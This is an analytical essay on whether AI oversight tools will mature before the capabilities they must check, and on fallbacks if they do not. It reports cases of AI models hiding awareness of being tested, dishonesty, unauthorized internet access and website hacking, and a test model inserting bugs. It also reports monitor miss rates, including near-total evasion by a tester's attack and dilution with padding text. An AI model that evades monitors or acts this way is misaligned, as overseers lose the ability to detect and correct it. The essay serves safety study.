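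The deadlines could also be too late even if Anthropic meets them all. The broad security improvements are due in July 2027, up to six months after the date when the company thinks AI could begin to automate the work of large research teams.

### The disputed date in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, published one with a much later date for interpretability. In that scenario, research on models' internals does not begin to do significantly better than ordinary observation of their behaviour until 2035. Researchers can then often tell whether a model is lying and can sometimes trace the reasons for a decision.

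AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a plain forecast. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The slowdown could delay both the need for interpretability and AI help with it. Quoting 2035 as the date the group expects in the actual world leaves out the condition that governments impose this delay.

In a forum discussion of the scenario, one critic argued that 2035 was far too late for AI to greatly improve interpretability, even within the story. By 2033, only half of the story's citizens have jobs, and the median American receives $200,000 a year from AI labour. The critic found it implausible that AI could replace so many workers two years before the interpretability advances. The critic thought the advances should come first, because AI able to set off an intelligence explosion around 2030 could presumably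 already do much of this research.

The critic also pointed out that the field got its current name only around 2020, so another nine years would be longer than its whole history, and that only a handful of people worked on it for several years. With more people joining, the critic expected the next three years to bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress as all previous years combined, or 4 to 80 times as much with AI help.

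One reply largely accepted the criticism and agreed that the scenario probably understated how useful interpretability would be by 2035, though its writer was somewhat less optimistic. The writer considered methods that use a model's internals a bit useful in mid-2026, and expected them to be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035 if events followed the scenario. The two sides therefore disagree less than the single date suggests. Much of the gap comes from the difference between a useful tool and one that beats ordinary observation by a wide margin.

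The critic's estimates do not determine when a tool will be mature, because nobody knows how much progress that requires. Suppose the field makes four times as much progress in the next three years as it has made so far, reaching five times today's level. Under the 1/t rule used earlier for effort, the chance that this is enough is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Under the more cautious rule, which has an upper limit of 1,000 times today's level, the chance is about 23%. If the field instead makes 80 times as much progress as it has so far, the chances are 99% and 64%.

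### Prediction markets

Few public prediction markets cover oversight tools, and those that do mostly measure something else. The examples here come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions its users write. The price of a "yes" share serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

The busiest market, with 789 traders, is Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…*. Traders are betting on whether anyone will have found, inside a language model, a useful pattern whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky will decide this by his own judgement. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower would not count, because programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. The market's probability of a yes was 26% in May 2026.

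That figure is weak evidence about oversight. A strange new pattern with no safety use could satisfy the question, while a tool that caught every lying model might not, because people understood lying well before 2006.

The Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, with eight traders. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's computations in detail, and GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019. The market resolves only when researchers agree that they have solved GPT-2 completely, and otherwise stays open indefinitely, so the 33% doesn't mean that researchers understand a third of the model. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that the title doesn't match this rule and suggested replacing the question.

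In one market relevant to monitoring, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025), traders bet on whether a leading model will stop reasoning in human language by the end of 2030. To count, the model must have millions of users, and the guiding test is whether people cannot follow its thinking. The price was 70% in February 2026, with 22 traders. If the yearly risk were constant, that would mean about 22% a year and 37% by the end of 2027. Such a model would make today's chain-of-thought monitors much less useful, so the market is in effect a forecast of when an existing tool might stop working. The price predates OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

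Another market, Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get*, measures progress by a company's income from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. In September 2025, its 16 traders put the probability at 64% for revenue above $10 million and 5% for $1 billion or more. The creator will settle the market with a best estimate. Customers might pay well for tools that improve a product even if those tools can't detect a deceptive model.

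### How to write a forecast that can be scored

A forecast about an oversight tool needs an exact date, a test, a passing score and someone independent to judge it. For example, a question could ask whether an outside evaluator will publish a test by December 31, 2027 in which auditors with an interpretability tool

- find the planted flaw in at least 15 of 20 models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6,
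- raise no false alarm on 60 models without a planted flaw, and
- find at least five more flaws than equally skilled auditors with the same budget but no such tool.

The numbers matter because a tool can do well on a small test by chance. If the auditors found only half of all flaws on average, they would find at least 14 out of 20 about 6% of the time, but at least 15 only about 2% of the time. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound models would have a less than 5% chance of checking 60 of them without a false alarm.

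A forecasting question about whether a tool will pass a test resolves to "no" if nobody runs the test, even if the tool would have passed. It is better to ask two questions, one about whether anyone will run the test and one about the result if they do, and to settle unusual cases in advance. The creator of a prediction market on whether ambitious interpretability would succeed by 2028 had not considered what to do if a hostile superintelligence took over and then solved the problem. When asked, the creator said that AI assistance was fine, but that in this case the market would be void or perhaps resolve to "no".

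Forecasters should also give a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by that date and expects events to clearly falsify it by the middle of 2027. It notes that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50%, while others are less clear. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how much this matters:

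score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the prediction fails, a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 and one who said 90% scores 0.81. The rule also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

Sceptics' forecasts also need to be checked against outcomes. The same Redwood article forecast that AI might speed up research engineering at leading companies about twofold by early 2027, and Anthropic had probably passed that level by autumn 2026.

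Even a well-scored calendar date does not show whether a tool arrived too late to check the capabilities it was meant for. A forecaster can instead use an event as the deadline, as Leike partly did. For example, a forecaster could ask whether a tool will pass the test above before any developer has a model with a 50% time horizon of 1,000 hours. That would work only if METR or another evaluator could measure such a horizon by then.

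## From arrival dates to a judgement on a strategy

To judge whether a tool is likely to arrive before the capability it must check, a forecaster needs a best guess for each date and an estimate of how far off each guess could be. With best guesses of 2031 for the tool and 2030 for the capability, the tool could easily come first if both guesses might be off by several years, but probably won't if both are accurate to within a few months.

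### The chance of arriving in time

Let T be the date when the tool is mature and C the date when models cross the capability threshold that makes it necessary. The means μT and μC are the forecaster's central estimates of those dates, and the standard deviations σT and σC measure how uncertain the estimates are. The correlation ρ, a number between −1 and 1, describes how the dates move together. It is positive if whatever brings one date forward usually brings the other forward too. If both dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that the tool comes first is

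P(T < C) = Φ((μC − μT) / √(σT² + σC² − 2ρσTσC)).

The numerator is the tool's expected lead over the threshold in years, which is negative if the forecaster expects the tool to be late. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so a tool with no expected lead has a 50% chance of arriving before the threshold.

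The following inputs are only illustrative. In April 2025, Amodei bet on a complete "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, which means between about 2030.3 and 2035.3, with a midpoint of 2032.8. He gave no probability for that range. If we read it as an 80% interval, each end is 1.28 standard deviations from the midpoint, so σT is 2.5/1.28, or 1.95 years. For the threshold, suppose μC is 2029 and σC is 2 years, which leaves about a 15% chance that models had already crossed it by December 2026. If the two dates are independent, ρ is 0 and the calculation is

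(2029 − 2032.8) / √(1.95² + 2²) = −3.8 / 2.79 = −1.36.

Φ(−1.36) is about 9%. The expected lateness, counting an early tool as zero years late, is 3.9 years.

AI could speed up both kinds of research, so the two arrival dates may be positively correlated. That makes a tool that is behind less likely to overtake the models, because it can do so only if something helps it more than the models or holds the models back more. If ρ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 3%. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would make the tool less late, but it would still come second. For the same reason, a positive correlation makes a tool that is ahead more likely to stay ahead.

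The table shows how the results change when one or two inputs change and the rest stay as they were.

| Assumptions | Chance the tool is in time | Expected lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 9% | 3.9 years |
| ρ = 0.5 | 3% | 3.8 years |
| ρ = −0.5 | 13% | 4.0 years |
| Threshold two years later (μC = 2031) | 26% | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's range read as a 60% interval (σT = 2.97) | 14% | 4.1 years |
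| Threshold in late 2027 (μC = 2027.9, σC = 1) | 1% | 4.9 years |
| Tool matures 17 years after the 2025 audits (μT = 2042, σT = 8) | 6% | 13.2 years |
| Less complete tool at the start of 2029 (μT = 2029, σT = 1) | 50% | 0.9 years |

The negative correlation could represent a developer that might move researchers from capabilities to oversight, which would make the tool arrive earlier and the threshold later. The late-2027 threshold roughly matches Cotra's naive extrapolation from Anthropic's recent acceleration. A tool that follows Amodei's timetable has almost no chance of arriving before it.

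Less confidence in the tool's date raises its chance of being in time from 9% to 14%, because a tool that is behind will be in time only if something unexpected happens, and that is more likely when the date is less certain. A plan can therefore look better just because its author knows less. In the 17-year row, which is an extreme case, about half of the 6% comes from dates before December 2026, when we know the tool was not mature. That row's expected lateness is also more than three times that of the main example, so the chance of being in time is not enough to judge a plan by.

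The last row makes the biggest difference. It assumes that Anthropic reaches its 2027 goal of a tool that reliably detects most problems, but about a year late. If that tool is good enough, the odds are even. The choice between a complete tool and a partial one matters more here than any plausible change to the threshold date.

### Where a single threshold misleads

The formula treats C as a definite day, but people may not agree on when a threshold was crossed, even afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what Anthropic told investors about one of its thresholds, a doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had occurred in the past. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate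 of progress and what it expected from future models.

One day before that filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy's threshold can be met either by a single model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by the doubled pace across models. METR finds a mid-July crossing plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against it, according to Zinner. People with access to the company's private data therefore cannot settle whether the crossing happened in July or four months later.

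Any plan to stop and wait for a late tool takes effect only once someone recognises that the threshold has been crossed. If the tool is 12 months late and recognition takes six months, models run unchecked for those six months even if the developer keeps its promise. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by letting the company act on what it expects as well as what it observes. But outsiders then have to trust the company's forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted.

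Most strategies also depend on more than one tool. Suppose a plan needs three, each with a 60% chance of arriving by its own threshold. If their chances are independent, the chance that all three arrive in time is 22%. If all three depend on the same breakthroughs, it could be as high as 60%.

A tool may not stay mature, as the decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra suggests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It makes sense to run the calculation separately for each tool and each generation of models it has to check.

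### Turning the probability into a decision

A 30% chance that a tool matures in time may be good enough or far too low, depending on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 5% if the developer goes ahead with a mature tool and 20% without one. The tool would then prevent three quarters of the disasters that would otherwise happen.

If the developer goes ahead regardless, the total risk is

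0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

Now suppose the developer has promised to wait for a late tool, and that the promise has a 50% chance of holding. When it holds, the developer goes ahead later with the tool, at a risk of 5%. The total falls to

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%) = 10.25%.

The promise lowers the risk by about a third without making the tool arrive any sooner. In general, if p is the chance that the tool is in time, h the chance that the commitment holds, and r₁ and r₀ the risks with and without the tool, the total risk is

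r₁ + (r₀ − r₁)(1 − p)(1 − h).

The developer faces the extra risk only if the tool is late and the commitment fails. Raising the tool's chance, p, from 30% to 40% lowers the total to 9.5%, while raising the commitment's chance, h, from 50% to 60% lowers it to 9.2%. Improving the commitment helps more because it is already the more reliable of the two, so ten points remove a fifth of the cases in which it fails but only a seventh of the cases in which the tool is late. The comparison assumes that ten points are equally hard to gain on either side, which may be far from true. More money can speed up research, but making a promise reliable may require a law or an agreement with competitors.

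The commitment matters even more if the tool has only the main example's 9% chance of being ready in time. Going ahead regardless then carries a risk of about 18.7%, and a commitment that holds half the time reduces it to about 11.8%.

These figures leave out the harm from waiting. A delay postpones the model's benefits, and a less careful competitor may use the time to get ahead. Let w be the extra chance of disaster, in percentage points, that a decision-maker would accept to avoid one such wait. The developer waits only when the tool is late and the commitment holds, so the expected harm from waiting is (1 − p) × h × w. The next table adds this harm for w = 5.

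| Option | Risk of disaster | Risk plus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead regardless | 15.5% | 15.5 |
| Commitment that holds half the time | 10.25% | 12.0 |
| The same, with 10 points more for the tool | 9.5% | 11.0 |
| The same, with 10 points more for the commitment | 9.2% | 11.3 |

Waiting is still clearly worthwhile, but improving the tool is now better than strengthening the commitment, because a better tool reduces waiting while a stronger commitment increases it. The ranking of these two options switches when w is 2.5 points. If w exceeds 15 points, which is the whole benefit of having the tool, the developer would do better to go ahead without it.

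The length of the wait also matters. In the main example, a tool that misses its threshold is late by an average of 4.3 years. If we deduct one point for each year of waiting, the average deduction is 4.3 points, and improving the tool is the better choice. If the threshold moves back two years, the average wait drops to about three years.

Competitors can make waiting riskier. Suppose that in half of the cases where the developer waits, a rival builds an equally dangerous model without the tool. The risk while waiting is then 12.5% instead of 5%, and the total rises from 10.25% to about 12.9%. This is still lower than 15.5%, so a commitment by one company can be worth making even when others might ignore it. Anthropic has been reluctant to commit alone. Its safety policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes the company as saying that "we cannot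 commit to following them unilaterally".

### Questions to put to a strategy

Each number in the decision corresponds to something that a developer can state in advance. Someone assessing a plan could ask:

- *Which tool does the plan need?* "Interpretability" is too vague. A tool that helps staff choose which transcripts to read has a much better chance of being in time than one that can show a model has no hidden goals.
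- *What are its error rates?* They determine how far the tool reduces the risk. If it prevented half of disasters instead of three quarters, the total risk with the half-reliable commitment would be 13.5% instead of 10.25%.
- *By when does the plan need it?* The answer should name the capability that makes the tool necessary and say how anyone will know that models have reached it.
- *Who acts on a bad result?* A tool prevents nothing if the developer ignores it. If the developer overrode one in five warnings that would have prevented a disaster, the risk with the tool would be 8%, not 5%, and the total would rise to 12.2%.
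- *What happens if the tool is late?* A plan without an answer is a plan to go ahead regardless, whatever its author intends.

It helps to judge a report's evidence separately from its conclusion, because a company that reaches a right conclusion from weak evidence may also rely on weak evidence when its conclusion is wrong. METR made this separation when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research but not the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the size of a staff survey and the framing of its questions, and concludes that the results provide little information about the overall level of risk.

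### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company assessed separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It considered six routes to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for later models, and copying a model's weights to an outside server. It rated each of its reasons for reassurance as weak or moderate.

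The assessment relies on a mixture of tools. Anthropic audited the model, monitored its training and its use inside the company, reviewed code changes and restricted access to sensitive systems. To address evaluation awareness, it mainly studied real work staff did with the model, since a model doing a real task is not in a test. It also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, which made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Interpretability played a supporting role, and the company did not claim that it could rule out hidden goals.

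Anthropic published more figures on error rates than most developers do. Its main monitor of staff use was the older Claude Opus 4.6, which read prompts, reasoning and actions after the fact. The table shows the share of cases flagged by the later version of this monitor, which reasons before it answers.

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Secret side tasks, with the model's reasoning visible | 97% |
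| Secret side tasks, without extended reasoning | 94% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The best attack strategy found by a METR tester | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

Which of these rates applies depends on what the model knows. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies heavily on secrecy. It argues that Mythos Preview did not know the weak points, could not guess them when asked, and had no chance to practise against the monitor. This argument is reasonable for this model, but it gets weaker as models get better at guessing, or if descriptions of the weak points enter training data.

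A second filter then discards 95% of flags before researchers see them. When staff inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, this filter let four through. With only five cases, the true share of such attacks it lets through could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

The alignment audit's most recent test was less encouraging. Anthropic had run four exercises with model organisms, and the audits succeeded in the first three. The audit missed the fourth organism, which inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour. The company considers the result consistent with its view that audits can miss behaviour that rarely or never appears under the conditions they cover.

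The monitors may be good enough, but Anthropic's calculation does not show that they would usually get a second chance to catch a model that attacks. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked once would probably attack several times. In support, it calculates that if a model attacks independently at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack can't exceed about 37%. However, much of the remaining 63% or more is the chance of no attacks at all. At the attack rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, the chances of zero, one, and two or more attacks are about 37%, 37% and 26%, so a model that attacks at all does so only once about 58% of the time. At lower attack rates, that percentage is even higher.

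The assessment covers a model that was already in use, so the relevant tools had to be ready at once, and in several respects they were not. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. For example, a technical fault gave the code that scores answers access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, which could have taught the model to control what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that it "must accelerate" its progress on reducing risk, but the assessment gives no dates or target error rates.

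Anthropic staff report strange model behaviour on an internal messaging system, then decide how much effort to spend investigating it. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare one with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well these investigations catch misaligned models or find effective fixes. This is the biggest gap in the assessment, because the benefit of detecting a problem, at any of the rates in the table, depends on what people do next. The public version of the assessment also doesn't specify any result that would automatically take the model out of use.

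**What happens if the tools are late?** Anthropic says it sees no fundamental barrier to keeping the risk low at current and near-future levels of ability, but that "success is far from guaranteed". It would probably assign a higher risk to a much more capable model with the same tendencies, and it expects to redo the analysis for new training runs that could change the result. It doesn't say what it would do if the risk became too high. In the decision model's terms, the assessment contains a lot of evidence about the tools and almost none about the commitment.

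Such a judgement can change within months. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", a rating that now covered newer models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. He also reports that the fault that exposed the model's reasoning had turned up in several other models, after Anthropic had more than once believed that it had removed almost all sources of the problem. Anthropic's new estimate was that the fault affected 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, lower than its April estimate, but Mowshowitz treats the new figures as minimums.

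Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points to evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The April assessment had disclosed that the main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, so a reader who checked where the published detection rates applied could have found this weakness in advance.

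Outside review could supply some of what is missing, but its value depends on the terms reviewers work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review of the August section as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. Reviewers working on those terms can find weak arguments but can't establish whether the underlying figures are right. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

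### The false-comfort objection

A more basic criticism is that promised tools give developers an excuse to keep going. If a company can say that a solution is on its way, staff, investors and governments have less reason to demand that it slow down. The tool may arrive only after the company has built the model, or not at all.

Anthropic described a similar effect when it explained the Mythos Preview rating. It considered the model its best aligned so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff had given Mythos Preview more access and less supervision because it seemed reliable. This greater exposure and the model's greater abilities together outweighed the improvement in alignment.

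Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the measures Anthropic plans to complete for its threshold on automated research, such as stronger security and more systematic audits. He thinks they would be useful but inadequate even if the company finished them all, because they do not address several of the dangers the company lists, including concentration of power. Steady progress through a list of measures can look like progress towards safety even if the list is too short. He would prefer the company to commit to what it will do if a particular thing happens. But he expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it and seems harmless.

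In the decision model, a research programme that raises the tool's chance from 30% to 40% lowers the total risk of disaster from 10.25% to 9.5%, if the commitment still has a 50% chance of holding. If the promise of a tool weakens the commitment, the gain shrinks, and it disappears when the commitment's chance of holding falls to about 42%. If that chance fell to 20%, the total risk would be 12.2%, which is higher than it would have been without the programme.

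People who favour building the tools can reply that this leaves out what unfinished tools already do. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools found signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so in its written reasoning. Monitoring also exposed several of the most dangerous actions during the model's early use inside Anthropic, along with some dishonesty that nothing else had detected. The company added training to discourage such behaviour, and all the severe incidents it observed involved earlier versions of the model.

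The monitor caught what the audit had missed in the fourth model organism, which supports combining methods, as Nanda also recommends. However, many of these safeguards depend on Claude models, which may share blind spots. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its models would cover for each other, and its staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check. Such manual checks find obvious misses more reliably than subtle ones.

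Suppose these partial tools reduce the risk of going ahead without a mature tool from 20% to 15%. If the mature tool's chance stays at 30% and the commitment's at 50%, the total risk falls from 10.25% to 8.5%, a bigger gain than adding ten points to either chance. False comfort would outweigh that benefit only if it cut the commitment's chance from 50% to below 25%. The reply is therefore stronger for tools that already partly work than for promises about future ones.

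The dispute then depends on what developers would do if nobody promised them a tool. If competition is so intense that the commitment has only a 10% chance of holding even without that promise, the total risk is 14.45%. Suppose the promise raised the tool's chance from 30% to 40% but left the commitment no chance of holding. The risk would still fall slightly, to 14%. False comfort does little damage when developers are already unlikely to hold back. Anthropic's reluctance to act alone suggests that a single company may be in this situation. The objection has more force when applied to governments. A legislature that would otherwise have required developers to wait might decide that a promising research programme made the law unnecessary.

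A developer can limit the problem by giving unfinished tools little weight in its decisions. Anthropic did roughly this when it considered whether Mythos Preview might poison the training data of its successors. It expected better methods for comparing models and for tracing behaviour to training data, which would make such poisoning harder to get away with. But it treated these future tools as only weak reassurance, and relied more on the lack of evidence that the model would try.

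## What to do if the tools are late

A developer that gives unfinished tools little weight still has to decide what to do until they are ready. It can delay a model or promise to stop under certain conditions. Governments can slow the whole industry by law or treaty. Both developers and governments can restrict how people use existing models.

| Fallback | What triggers it | Time it could buy | Main cost | How it fails |
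|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay by one company | The company's own judgement | Days to weeks | Part of the company's lead | Rivals carry on, or research continues during the delay |
| Promise to stop under set conditions | A test result or a threshold | As long as the condition holds | Part of the company's lead | The company rewrites the promise |
| National law | A new model or a regulator's decision | Months | Part of the country's lead | Foreign developers catch up |
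| International agreement | A decision by several governments | Years | Later benefits and intrusive monitoring | Someone cheats undetected |
| Limits on use | A new model or a failed audit | Varies | Less useful models | The danger arises where the limit doesn't apply |

### Delays by a single company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In his announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gave the main reasons as protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and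 that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

The company also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The six-week training delay probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates a median effect of two to three days (Lifland, 2026). The estimate comes from the group's simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. Researchers in the simulation keep working during the delay, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given them. Losing two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running 5% to 7% slower during the delay. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

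The 14-day wait delays AI progress more if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over its research. Lifland estimates that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

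Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait badly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. He assumes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, so six waits would add up to only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one. The simulated delay is shorter because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

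All of these figures are much smaller than the 4.3 years by which a late tool misses its threshold in the earlier worked example. But the six-week delay is meant only to let Anthropic improve its security and alignment work before one particular model exists, and for that it gains the full six weeks. A company delay is therefore reasonable when a tool is a month from completion, but not when it still needs a scientific breakthrough.

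The pause would also use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily check what a company gets in return for pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

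### Promises to stop

A company can reduce its own discretion by stating in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that general promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it only recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

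Both changes make a company's response to late safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. This weakens the promise in a close race, when the pressure to go ahead is strongest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

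Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. If the tools were late, the limits would stay in place for longer.

The hard part is choosing the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki himself raised. Companies' pretraining losses are hard to compare, loss is a poor guide to specific dangers, it doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter "z" would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They consider the proposal worthwhile but weaker than other ways of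 slowing development.

A leading company could also pause first and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. It would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. One company can do this alone, without waiting for an agreed definition of a pause, and the option to resume limits its losses if nobody follows.

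In a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Irving disputes that getting companies to agree to conditional pauses is strictly easier than convincing them to pause. A company that agrees to a conditional pause has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence informed by game theory, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Under Irving's plan, a similar difficulty would arise later, when the company has to judge whether its pause has led others to pause. Lifland's estimates suggest that it also matters a great deal whether the pause covers smaller experiments. If a company stops only its large training runs, most of the research that leads to the next model can continue.

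### Slowing a whole country

A law removes the worry about domestic rivals because it applies to all of them. Amodei proposes that Congress require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

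Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They note that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

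Making researchers wait to use new models slows them more when progress is fast. If new models double the pace of research every six months, researchers limited to models at least 60 days old work at about 79% of the speed they would reach with the newest one. If the pace doubles every two months, they work at 50%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a nine-month wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. With a doubling every six months, that wait would cut the speed to about 35%.

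The simulated delays should not be taken too literally. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a similar model, in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a measured improvement has real value. The model predicts that AI will surpass top experts across most work in February 2029. If that judgement instead improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. This one uncertain assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, nearly five times as much as the 60-day wait did.

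A waiting period can also give auditors time with each model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at ten days and could rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up until training resumed.

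Fixed waits have an important advantage over a power to block dangerous models, because an agency can enforce a waiting period without knowing whether the model has hidden goals. A regulator deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable needs the same oversight tools that are late. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested judgements, because no one can measure the risks well.

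The same is true of limits on computing power. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on all computing power used for AI research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The hard caps are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned models, and the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually.

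*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much time such limits could add. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. Six more doublings would take 21 months at the recent pace and 42 months at half that pace, so the slowdown would add 21 months. But the model assumes that software can't improve at a runaway pace on a fixed supply of chips. If AI can speed up research enough to make that happen, slower growth in computing power would add less time.

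### Spending a national lead

A country that slows down while others continue uses up its lead. In 2025, Amodei hoped to use a lead of one or two years to work on interpretability. By November 2026, he estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A country that used all of a nine-month lead to wait for the tools would have no margin if they took ten months.

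Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. Suppose the United States has a nine-month lead and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in 18 months. In that time, the United States makes nine months of progress at its original pace instead of 18, a delay of nine months. If China's pace falls by a quarter, it takes 36 months to catch up and the delay doubles to 18 months.

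Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their argument may justify delays of weeks or months, but the gap in the main example is several years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.

### Buying years through an agreement

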